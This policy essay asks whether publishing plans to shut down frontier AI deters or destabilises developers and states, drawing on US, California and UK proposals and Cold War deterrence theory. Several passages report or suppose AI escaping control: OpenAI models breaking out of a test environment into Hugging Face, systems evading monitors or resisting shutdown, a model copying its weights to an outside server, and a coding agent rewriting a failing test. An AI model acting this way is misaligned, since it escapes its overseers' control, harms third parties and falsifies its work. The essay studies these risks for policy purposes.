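# Publishing plans to shut down or restrict frontier AI: does it deter or destabilise?

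## What plans exist to stop or restrict frontier AI, and which are public?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the largest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain drafted emergency powers to halt or restrict these systems. AI companies have published conditions under which they would pause their own work, and some strategists want states to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage. These are all intervention plans, which are prepared plans by a company, a government or a group of states to halt, restrict, seize or sabotage an AI system or project.

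Anyone who holds a plan to stop or restrict frontier AI has to decide how much of it to publish. A developer or rival state that knows about the plan may hold back, but it may also hurry or hide what it is doing. Nobody has directly measured which of these reactions publication produces, and most of the plans are proposals that no official has had the chance to use. This section begins with what the plans contain and how much of each is public.

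### The parts of a plan and the people who read it

A plan to stop or restrict frontier AI has five parts, and its holder can publish any of them without the rest. The legal authority is the statute or other power that allows someone to intervene. The trigger is the event or measurement that calls for intervention, such as a certain number of deaths or a model's score on a test of hacking skill. The procedure sets out who decides, on what evidence, and how the affected party can object. The means are the tools for intervening, such as a legal order, a cut in computing power or a cyberattack. The targets are the particular systems, companies or buildings that someone has prepared to use those tools against.

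A government's declaratory policy is what it says in public about when and how it would act, as distinct from its internal plans. For example, a government could announce that it will stop any model that passes a certain threshold, but keep secret which data centre would lose power first. A red line is a stated limit that should bring a response if crossed.

Different readers look for different parts of a plan. A developer mostly needs the trigger, which determines what it can safely train or release, and the procedure, which determines how long a mistaken order would last. A rival state has more use for the means and the targets, which reveal what the plan's holder can do and what an attacker might disable beforehand. Allies whose banks or hospitals run on a foreign company's model want to know whether an order would cut them off. Customers at home have the same worry and need enough warning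 to arrange a backup. The public will read the headline at most, but politicians answer to the public and may find it hard not to keep a well-known promise after a disaster.

Deterrence means discouraging someone from acting by making them expect that the act will fail or leave them worse off. Threatening to make the act fail is deterrence by denial, and threatening penalties even if it succeeds is deterrence by punishment. Both depend on assurance, the promise to leave those who comply alone, because a developer that expects to be shut down whatever it does has little reason to be careful.

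As a deterrent, a plan might lead a developer to postpone a risky training run, fix its off switch before a release or report a model's escape early, or lead a state to pause a project. A plan destabilises if it makes racing, concealment, pre-emptive attack or escalation more likely. Signs of this would be a company rushing to finish a model before a limit takes effect, moving its computing power abroad or leaving incidents out of its reports, or a state hiding its data centres and preparing to strike first.

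If incident reports fall after a law passes, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the models became safer or the companies stopped looking for incidents. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because the only visible result is that a release didn't happen, and the developer might have postponed it anyway.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed public example is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. A kill switch is any technical or legal arrangement, rarely a single switch, for stopping an AI system quickly. Under the bill, companies would build the means of stopping their own models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use those means. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that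 there would be no button in a government building.

The sponsors introduced the bill after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused the incident while the company was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Ted Lieu's office, gives the escape as a reason for the bill, along with the Commerce Department's use of an export law in June to shut down two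 Anthropic models. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the escape probably influenced the bill's timing more than its wording.

The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. It would apply only if the company operating the system also offers it to outsiders, through a programming interface or a hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The bill would therefore not cover a laboratory that trains a very large model but sells nothing, or, presumably, a government project. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so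 the thresholds could change.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One type of covered incident is conduct that neither developer nor operator intended and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. California's existing frontier AI law sets much higher thresholds, with catastrophic risk starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

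The remaining triggers in the House bill do not require any harm. One is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. Another is the system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of this scenario include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

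Read literally, loss of control is a very broad category. It would include a coding agent that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the bug, because the agent is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but nobody would want Homeland Security to intervene in that case. The response would therefore depend heavily on the Secretary's judgement, and a developer could predict the response to ten deaths far better than the response to an unusual log entry.

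It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the escape its sponsors cite, because a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is deliberate adversarial testing to find a system's flaws. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The government could argue that the testing ended when the models left the test environment, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the breach still fell under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The sponsors also describe the bill as giving power over any system that can cause catastrophic harm, but the text requires an incident to have happened, so a dangerous capability alone would not be enough.

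Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated scheme for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The measures would range from slowing the system or reducing its computing power, through disabling one capability, to suspension and full shutdown, with the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office presents this graduated response as something the Act would establish, but the text requires the Secretary only to consider it. The only firm limit on emergency orders is that the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

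A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A mistaken order could keep a product offline for a week before the department finished its first review.

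Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and a hearing. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from that system. The fine would be a much smaller share of revenue for the largest developers, and a company that believed it was days from an important lead might decide to pay it.

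In deterrence terms, the order works by denial and the fine by punishment. The bill offers companies little assurance. A company avoids a penalty if it corrects a trivial violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, but the bill has no provision for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

Most of the rules would be public. Anyone can already read the proposed authority, triggers, procedure and measures, and CISA would have 180 days after enactment to publish on its website voluntary standards for shutting down a covered system. The targets would be public only as a category, although few candidates meet the revenue and computing thresholds. The US House of Representatives bill would exempt non-public information submitted by covered companies from the Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal disclosure laws. The exemption would cover incident reports,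 which are due within 15 days of a company learning of an incident, and presumably any description of how a company's off switch works and who can operate it.

The orders themselves would be only partly public. The bill doesn't require the department to publish them, and the follow-up report goes to Congress. An order to suspend a service with millions of users would become public when the company told them about it, but an order to suspend one suspicious account might never become known. The bill also doesn't specify what evidence would persuade the Secretary or which measure would follow which incident. Officials could publish a playbook covering these decisions, keep it secret, or improvise.

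### What "shutdown" can mean

There are very different ways to interrupt an AI system, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, tries to sort them by where someone could intervene. It starts with the emergency shutdown systems that refineries and chemical plants have used for years, then goes through the "intervention levels" of an AI system, from chips and data centres, through the software that runs a model, to the networks that let it act on other computers.

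Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control at that level, who may not be the developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions, and broader actions may do more collateral damage. On a network, an operator can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, someone can disconnect one chip or cut power to the whole building, which also shuts down everything else running there.

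The suitable switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict that person's access, or a network operator can filter the address. An agent that has left its test environment unnoticed is harder to stop, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect that doing so may take several broader interventions and more coordination between their owners. Before issuing an order, an official would need to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive intervention that would halt it, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

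Of the owners in this scheme, the House bill mainly reaches one, the large company that operates the model. That is enough while the model runs on machines the company controls. But suppose a system gains access to its own weights, which is one of the bill's triggers, and copies them to a rented server elsewhere. The developer could stop every copy it hosts, and the escaped one would keep running. A cloud provider or network operator could stop that copy, but the bill's emergency power is directed at covered companies.

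A published promise to "shut down" dangerous AI conveys little if it gives no further detail. A developer can't tell whether to expect a blocked account or the shutdown of a whole data centre, and other tenants in the same building can't tell whether they are at risk. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that American proposals leave dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it is justified. This criticism applies only partly to the House bill, which names the decision-maker and lists the measures but defines the loss-of-control trigger vaguely.

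### Other governments' plans

In the US Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the country. The companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and doctors' prescription software, as A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill's prospects had already looked poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before Congress, including Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, none with a timetable for a vote. Kennedy's proposal is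 also less likely to deter developers than the House bill, because a developer that controls its own switch has no government shutdown order to fear.

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law but did not impose a kill switch. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

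The officials' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that the state be able to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), an order would take effect at once, but the developer could seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger was over. Unlike the House bill, the proposal allows action before an incident and provides for ending the restriction. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut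 them down. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes adding a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

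California already makes some safety information public and keeps some confidential, much as the House bill would. Its 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but exempts from the state's public records act their critical incident reports and their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. They would also get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. Notice would help operators, but it seems ill-suited to an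 emergency in which an autonomous system is spreading between computers.

In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled another amendment for an emergency power of this kind, and the government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a government spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials were still considering narrower interventions. A public refusal is also declaratory policy, and this one gives developers in Britain some reason to think that no general shutdown order is coming, whatever officials may have prepared in private.

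China's National Emergency Response Plan, which the central government revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks it covers, and a national standards committee has issued a technical guide to emergencies at generative AI services. Both documents are public, but government departments may also have their own unpublished plans. For every country, the table below leaves out any plans that the government has kept secret.

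| Plan | What it would do | What is public | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Require a kill switch that the developer controls | The proposed duty | Fast-track attempt blocked, 16 September 2026 |
| California executive order and report | Let the state order an emergency halt | The order, and the report's proposed trigger and procedure; existing law shields incident reports | Legislation drafted; governor seeks passage within 30 days of 23 November 2026 |
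| Amendments to the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres | The proposed powers and the government's reply | Government rejected a kill switch, 11 September 2026 |
| China's National Emergency Response Plan and technical guide | Bring AI into national emergency planning and guide the handling of incidents | The plan and the guide | Plan revised in 2025 |

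## When must a threat be public to deter?

A government can stop an AI project with a secret plan, but the plan can't deter the people running the project unless they know about it. Most of the theory about what they must know, and whether it must be public, comes from Cold War strategy. That theory concerns states that threaten each other with force, so it only partly applies to a regulator and a company. A company can take the regulator to court, and the regulator doesn't risk a war by acting.

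### What the target has to know

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat is useless against someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself. His example was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats warned Mossadegh that his obstinacy over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company might damage his country, but they apparently couldn't tell whether he took in the warning.

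A target can also understand a threat but not believe it. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. A threat to defend the homeland is credible even if unspoken, but a government has to convince others that it would fight for another country. Similarly, developers need no announcement to believe that a government would act against a model that was taking down the electricity grid, but they would need persuading that it would halt a profitable model that had done no harm yet.

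Schelling advised those who want to persuade an adversary to get rid of their own alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and its enemy can see that. The AI equivalent would be a law that automatically triggers a shutdown when a model crosses a threshold and gives officials no chance to reconsider. The AI Kill Switch Act instead leaves the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

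The target also has to know how to avoid the threatened action. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling wrote that the victim must understand which behaviour will bring the violence and which will prevent it, and may need to be told what the threatener does not want from him. That understanding is part of the assurance a threat needs, and a trigger as vague as the House bill's "loss-of-control scenario" weakens it.

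### How sure the target has to be

Take a developer that is considering a training run the government might stop. It gains G if nobody stops the run, loses C if somebody does, and gets nothing if it holds back. If p is the developer's own estimate of the chance of a stop, going ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pC to it on average. That falls below zero, and the developer holds back, when

p > G / (G + C)

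Under this condition, the government's real readiness matters only through what the developer thinks of it, so publishing the plans can strengthen or weaken deterrence.

With G = 10 and C = 5, the cut-off is 10/15, or about 0.67, and the developer drops the run if it thinks the chance of a stop is higher than that. Suppose it has heard only rumours of a plan and puts the chance at 0.4. The government then publishes the plan, which has staff, legal authority and a way into the data centre. The developer raises its estimate to 0.7 and drops the run. But suppose the developer had expected a stronger plan and started at 0.7, and the published plan relies on an agency with no engineers. The developer lowers its estimate to 0.5 and goes ahead with a run it would have dropped if the government had not published.

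| Developer's estimate of the chance of a stop | Average result of going ahead if G = 10 | Average result of going ahead if G = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +4 | +22 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +17.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +8.5 |

If the prize is 40, the cut-off rises to 0.89 and neither plan deters. The government could bring the cut-off back down to 0.67 with a heavier penalty that raises the developer's loss from 5 to 20. Better publicity for the existing penalty would not lower it. The prize, G, is very large for a company or state that thinks the next model will decide who leads the industry or the world.

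The condition also assumes that a stop takes the gain away, so it describes denial. For punishment, where the offender keeps what it took, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) states in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that the probability of punishment times its cost must exceed the gain. With a gain of G = 10 and a cost of C = 5, no such threat can work, even if punishment is certain. With C = 20, the developer must believe the chance of punishment is above 0.5, compared with 0.33 if a stop also cancels the gain. An order that halts a model in training is therefore a stronger deterrent than an equally costly fine after release.

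Real developers have choices that the formula leaves out. They can hurry or hide the run, which makes it less likely to be stopped even if the plan doesn't change.

### What it costs to comply

So far we have assumed that the government leaves a developer alone if it holds back, so holding back yields zero. If the developer thinks there is a chance q of a shutdown even if it complies, the cut-off rises to (G + qC) / (G + C). With the original numbers and q = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.8, so the strong plan, which the developer believed with probability 0.7, no longer deters. Going ahead loses 0.5 on average, compared with 2 for complying.

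In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, hackers with links to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. They had already shown that they could do harm, but victims had little reason to think that paying would get their files back. A week later, only about 300 had paid. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on how states coerce each other, uses the case to illustrate an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more severe and more credible also make it harder to believe that compliance will bring relief.

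The chapter traces the problem to three causes, each with a plausible counterpart in AI. First, a government may tie one punishment to several demands, so conceding one brings no relief. A developer in trouble over both safety and export rules would gain little by conceding on safety. Second, someone else may punish the target even if it concedes. California could still halt a company that had satisfied Homeland Security, if the state's proposal became law. Third, conceding may reveal something that leads to new demands, which gives a developer a reason not to report that its model escaped.

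Deliberate vagueness can make all this worse. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States tried to keep Japan guessing about oil supplies, and when Japanese negotiators offered concessions, President Roosevelt added conditions. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and attacked. This is the chapter's reading of a much-disputed episode, and no theory of coercion fully explains the decision of a militaristic government. Still, it suggests that vagueness about the promise to lift pressure in return for compliance is more dangerous than vagueness about the threat.

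Publicity doesn't reliably make the promise more credible either. The chapter suggests that elections, rival centres of power and norms of open diplomacy may make it harder for democracies to give credible assurances. A published rule for lifting an order, like the one California officials have proposed, would at least give a developer something to cite in court.

### Tying hands in public

The case for making threats publicly owes most to the political scientist James Fearon's work on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and not carrying it out. As Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Fearon's 1994 article gives two reasons why these costs should make the target think a response more likely. A leader who is willing to risk them shows that he is serious, because a bluffer would be more reluctant. Once he has made the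 threat, the damage he would suffer by backing down may also give him a reason to act that he didn't have before. The danger is that both sides may commit themselves before either understands how determined the other is, and then fight over something neither thought worth a war.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat credible, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by ensuring that he will suffer later if he backs down, and sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilise troops. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves do both. Preparations to stop an AI system might also do both. A government that hires engineers, installs cut-offs in data centres and runs drills has spent money that a bluffer would save, and a minister who has been seen at the drills will find inaction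 harder to explain. Developers would have to notice these preparations to be deterred by them, but they wouldn't have to read the plan.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates the size of audience costs country by country, finds that higher costs lead to more peace worldwide. A country with higher audience costs is more inclined to start disputes, because it can expect its opponent to back down, but its opponents are less inclined to start disputes with it, and the second effect is larger in the estimates. The result depends on the paper's model and concerns interstate disputes in which no side gains anything like a permanent advantage.

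Frontier AI might give a country enough of an advantage to threaten its rivals' survival, or governments might at least think so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI this way. A public vow would reassure them only if an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs are that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefited, and a later president might have different intentions anyway. A modest reassurance may be enough, however, if rivals aren't sure that such an advantage is possible or that the United States wants to exploit it.

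### Threatening in private

Governments often make private threats, even though on Fearon's account these seem to lack credibility, because nobody at home will know if the leader abandons them. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, explains this with a model in which the target also has a domestic audience. A leader who gives way to a public ultimatum is punished at home, but may avoid this if the threat was private. In the model a private threat can therefore be as effective at making the target back down as a fully credible public one, even though the target believes it less. Kurizaki illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute.

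To simplify, suppose that the humiliation of yielding in public lowers the target's payoff by 2. With G = 10 and C = 5, as before, the target will yield to a public threat only if it puts the chance of a stop above 0.8, but to a private threat if it puts the chance above 0.67. If it puts the chance at 0.7, it will therefore yield only if the threat is private.

Giving in to a public threat is probably harder for a state than for a company. The Chinese government seems unlikely to halt a leading laboratory's work in response to a televised American deadline, and a little more likely to delay it quietly after a private conversation between officials. A company that pauses a release may even be praised for its caution.

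Private threats can also carry information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) mentions Anne Sartori's argument that states want to keep a reputation for meaning what they say, because they will need to be believed in the future. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) adds that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states. A government that cares little about an issue has reason to avoid that risk, so the other side can take a threat as some evidence that the government cares.

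### A test in the Berlin archives

The most direct evidence on whether people believe public or private threats comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to push the Western allies out of the city. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) collected more than 18,000 declassified documents. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, CIA translations of broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said in public, and internal White House papers showed how American officials judged Soviet intentions. Katagiri and Min also used *The New York Times* to identify 91 hostile acts, mostly soldiers detaining or delaying Western convoys.

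Katagiri and Min classified a sample of passages by hand, by whether each expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They then checked whether the White House produced more papers expressing concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or hostile acts. In their main estimates for senior officials, one additional private threat was associated with 2 to 3 per cent more such papers in the short term, one additional public threat with about 1 per cent more, and one additional hostile act with roughly 4 to 6 per cent more. Public statements also varied more than private ones in how threatening they were, which Katagiri and Min attribute to the number of audiences they had to address.

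The same confusion arose later, in October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious, but many Soviet leaders decided that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate. Officials in Beijing could just as easily read an American kill-switch bill as a message to American voters.

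The Berlin result is weaker than it looks. The uncertainty range of the public estimate for senior officials includes the private estimate, so the gap between them could be due to chance. Tense weeks may also have produced both private threats and worried memos without one causing the other. The study measures what the White House believed but doesn't directly measure whether it gave way. The public statements also came from a dictatorship that broadcast constantly and had little to fear from its voters, so this is not the best test of audience costs. A statute that Congress has debated and passed should stand out more than one of 10,000 Soviet press items.

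By contrast, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment on 1,203 US citizens, found that both kinds of threat made respondents think a country more likely to stand firm, and that public threats did so slightly more. But the respondents were ordinary citizens judging invented crises, whereas the Berlin papers record what officials thought in a real one. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that a threat must be public to be believed. The stronger lesson from Berlin is that actions are more convincing than words. For an AI plan, those actions would be inspections, working cut-offs and orders that officials have already enforced.

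### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that preferred a softer policy punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back down. Voters care more about a policy's results than about whether it matches what the leader said, and they care about national honour whether or not the leader made a threat. Authoritarian governments don't interpret democratic threats in the way the theory requires.

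Even a leader who has made a threat can usually avoid carrying it out. Snyder and Borghard list several ways, such as claiming that the opponent's act wasn't the kind the threat covered, or that some small gesture had already fulfilled it. AI plans make such claims easy. A Homeland Security secretary who didn't want to act could say that the incident happened during "structured testing", which the House bill exempts, or that slowing a model down for an afternoon was a proportionate response.

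Other work supports the view that leaders like to keep their options open. *Going Private*, which examines American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994, finds that presidents were less likely to speak publicly when the national interests at stake were modest. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands altogether, because a binding promise could drag them into the wrong war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 2012 that democratic leaders prefer not to commit themselves, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that factors other than audience costs better explain how crises end. Slantchev answered that part of this criticism is misplaced, since audience cost theory doesn't claim that democracies are better at generating such costs.

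Audience cost theory is hard to test. If leaders fear audience costs, they will avoid bluffs that might incur them, and historians will find few leaders who were punished for bluffing. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the doubts about the theory but think that historical case studies are much less effective at testing it than the critics suppose. The absence of punished bluffers is therefore weak evidence that leaders can bluff without being punished.

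Still, Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs played a minor part where the public already wanted a hard line, and that seems the safest guide for AI. Voters would probably demand action after an incident that had killed ten people, and a published promise would add to the pressure. But many of them would rather keep the service if the incident were an unauthorised change to a model's safety settings that hurt nobody. A developer might reasonably believe the published plan in the first case and discount it in the second.

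### Ambiguity and the commitment trap

Governments often try to deter with a threat without committing themselves to carry it out. In 1991, before the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. His administration stayed vague in public, and his secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately gave Iraq's foreign minister the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible. Baker later called the approach "calculated ambiguity".

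Sagan finds the evidence inconclusive on whether American threats deterred Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq didn't use them, and Iraqi officials later said that the threats were the reason. But the officials had a motive to present Iraq as the victim of nuclear threats. Bush's warning letter had also forbidden terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields anyway.

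Bush, Baker and others then published memoirs that revealed the private decision. Sagan worried that future presidents, afraid of sounding like bluffers, would make their threats more explicit. Ambiguity suits a government whose plan is weaker than people fear, because publishing the plan would lower their estimate of it. But developers can work this out too. If governments with strong plans publish them, silence begins to look like weakness, unless a government has another good reason for it, such as hiding military means from an enemy.

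A clear threat has its own problem, which Sagan calls the "commitment trap". Leaders can't easily change an opponent's view of their interests or military strength by making a statement, but the statement does increase the damage to their reputation if they fail to act. The prospect of that damage makes the threat credible and also pushes leaders to carry it out when they would rather not.

In September 1962, President Kennedy said publicly that the United States would act if Cuba acquired offensive weapons. When American officials found Soviet missiles there in October, Kennedy felt bound by his own words. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. He then made another threat, to treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack and retaliate fully. Schelling thought that simply affirming this policy must have made full-scale nuclear war somewhat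 more likely if a single missile had gone off.

Publishing a red line can make shutdowns more common even if fewer developers cross it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication cuts the chance of a developer crossing the line from 30 to 10 per cent, but raises the chance that the government responds to a crossing with a shutdown from 20 to 80 per cent. Crossings fall by two-thirds, but the overall chance of a shutdown rises from 6 to 8 per cent. That is worth accepting if shutdowns do little harm, but it may not be if hospitals and banks depend on the model.

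The trap matters only if the threat fails, but even a credible threat can fail. Sagan notes that the threat may come after the opponent has already decided to act, and that the opponent may stay just under the threshold or hope that nobody will trace the act. All of these could happen with AI. A developer may also cross a red line by accident, as OpenAI did when its models escaped in July. Deterrence can make companies more careful, but it can't eliminate accidents, so a government that publishes a red line should expect to have to choose between ordering a shutdown it doesn't want and breaking its promise.

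A government can't rely on vague wording to avoid committing itself, because its officials may speak more explicitly. The Clinton administration kept Bush's ambiguity, but its officials didn't always stick to it. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that the country would use nuclear weapons against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Foreign governments and newspapers took such remarks for official policy, and Sagan argues that this alone can put a country's reputation at stake. Similarly, an agency head who tells a journalist that the government "will shut down" the next escaped model could put the government's reputation at stake, even if its AI plan is carefully hedged.

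Sagan's trap is weaker if the doubts about audience costs are right. If leaders can drop a threat with little political damage, as Snyder and Borghard suggest, a government runs little risk of being pushed into an unwanted shutdown. But its published threat also deters less, because a public commitment adds to deterrence only by making it harder to back down.

### Can a classified plan deter?

Critics of secret preparation argue that a classified plan may be useful in an emergency but can't deter a developer or rival state that doesn't know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, on which Schelling advised, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter attack but is attacked before it has told anyone the machine exists.

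The argument holds against a plan that the government keeps entirely to itself, but it doesn't show that the government has to publish. Officials can privately describe the trigger to a rival's ambassador, or show a company's executives how quickly they could cut off its computing power. Kurizaki and Trager give reasons why the other side might take such a message seriously, and the Berlin archives suggest that the White House took private Soviet messages at least as seriously as public threats. Secrecy also makes it easier for the other side to give way. The Cuban crisis ended with a secret American offer to withdraw missiles from Turkey, alongside a pledge not to invade Cuba, though *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that the pledge mattered more than the missile offer.

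But a private warning gives the recipient less protection. A company can't easily hold officials to an assurance they gave by phone, and its competitors may suspect that it got better terms. A message between governments can also be mistranslated, or withheld by an official who doesn't want to pass on bad news. Such failures would matter a great deal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

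Private warnings reach only the people officials already know about. Officials could give the few large American developers the same briefing within a week. But a laboratory that rents computing power through several intermediaries, or a start-up that hasn't yet trained its first large model, would get no briefing and could learn the limit only if the government published it.

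## Would a declared plan to sabotage AI projects deter rival states?

The best-known plan for states to threaten each other's AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in a March 2025 paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it might be able to overpower every other country if no rival had it, or might endanger everyone by losing control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it, and they think a government that expects sabotage will hold back.

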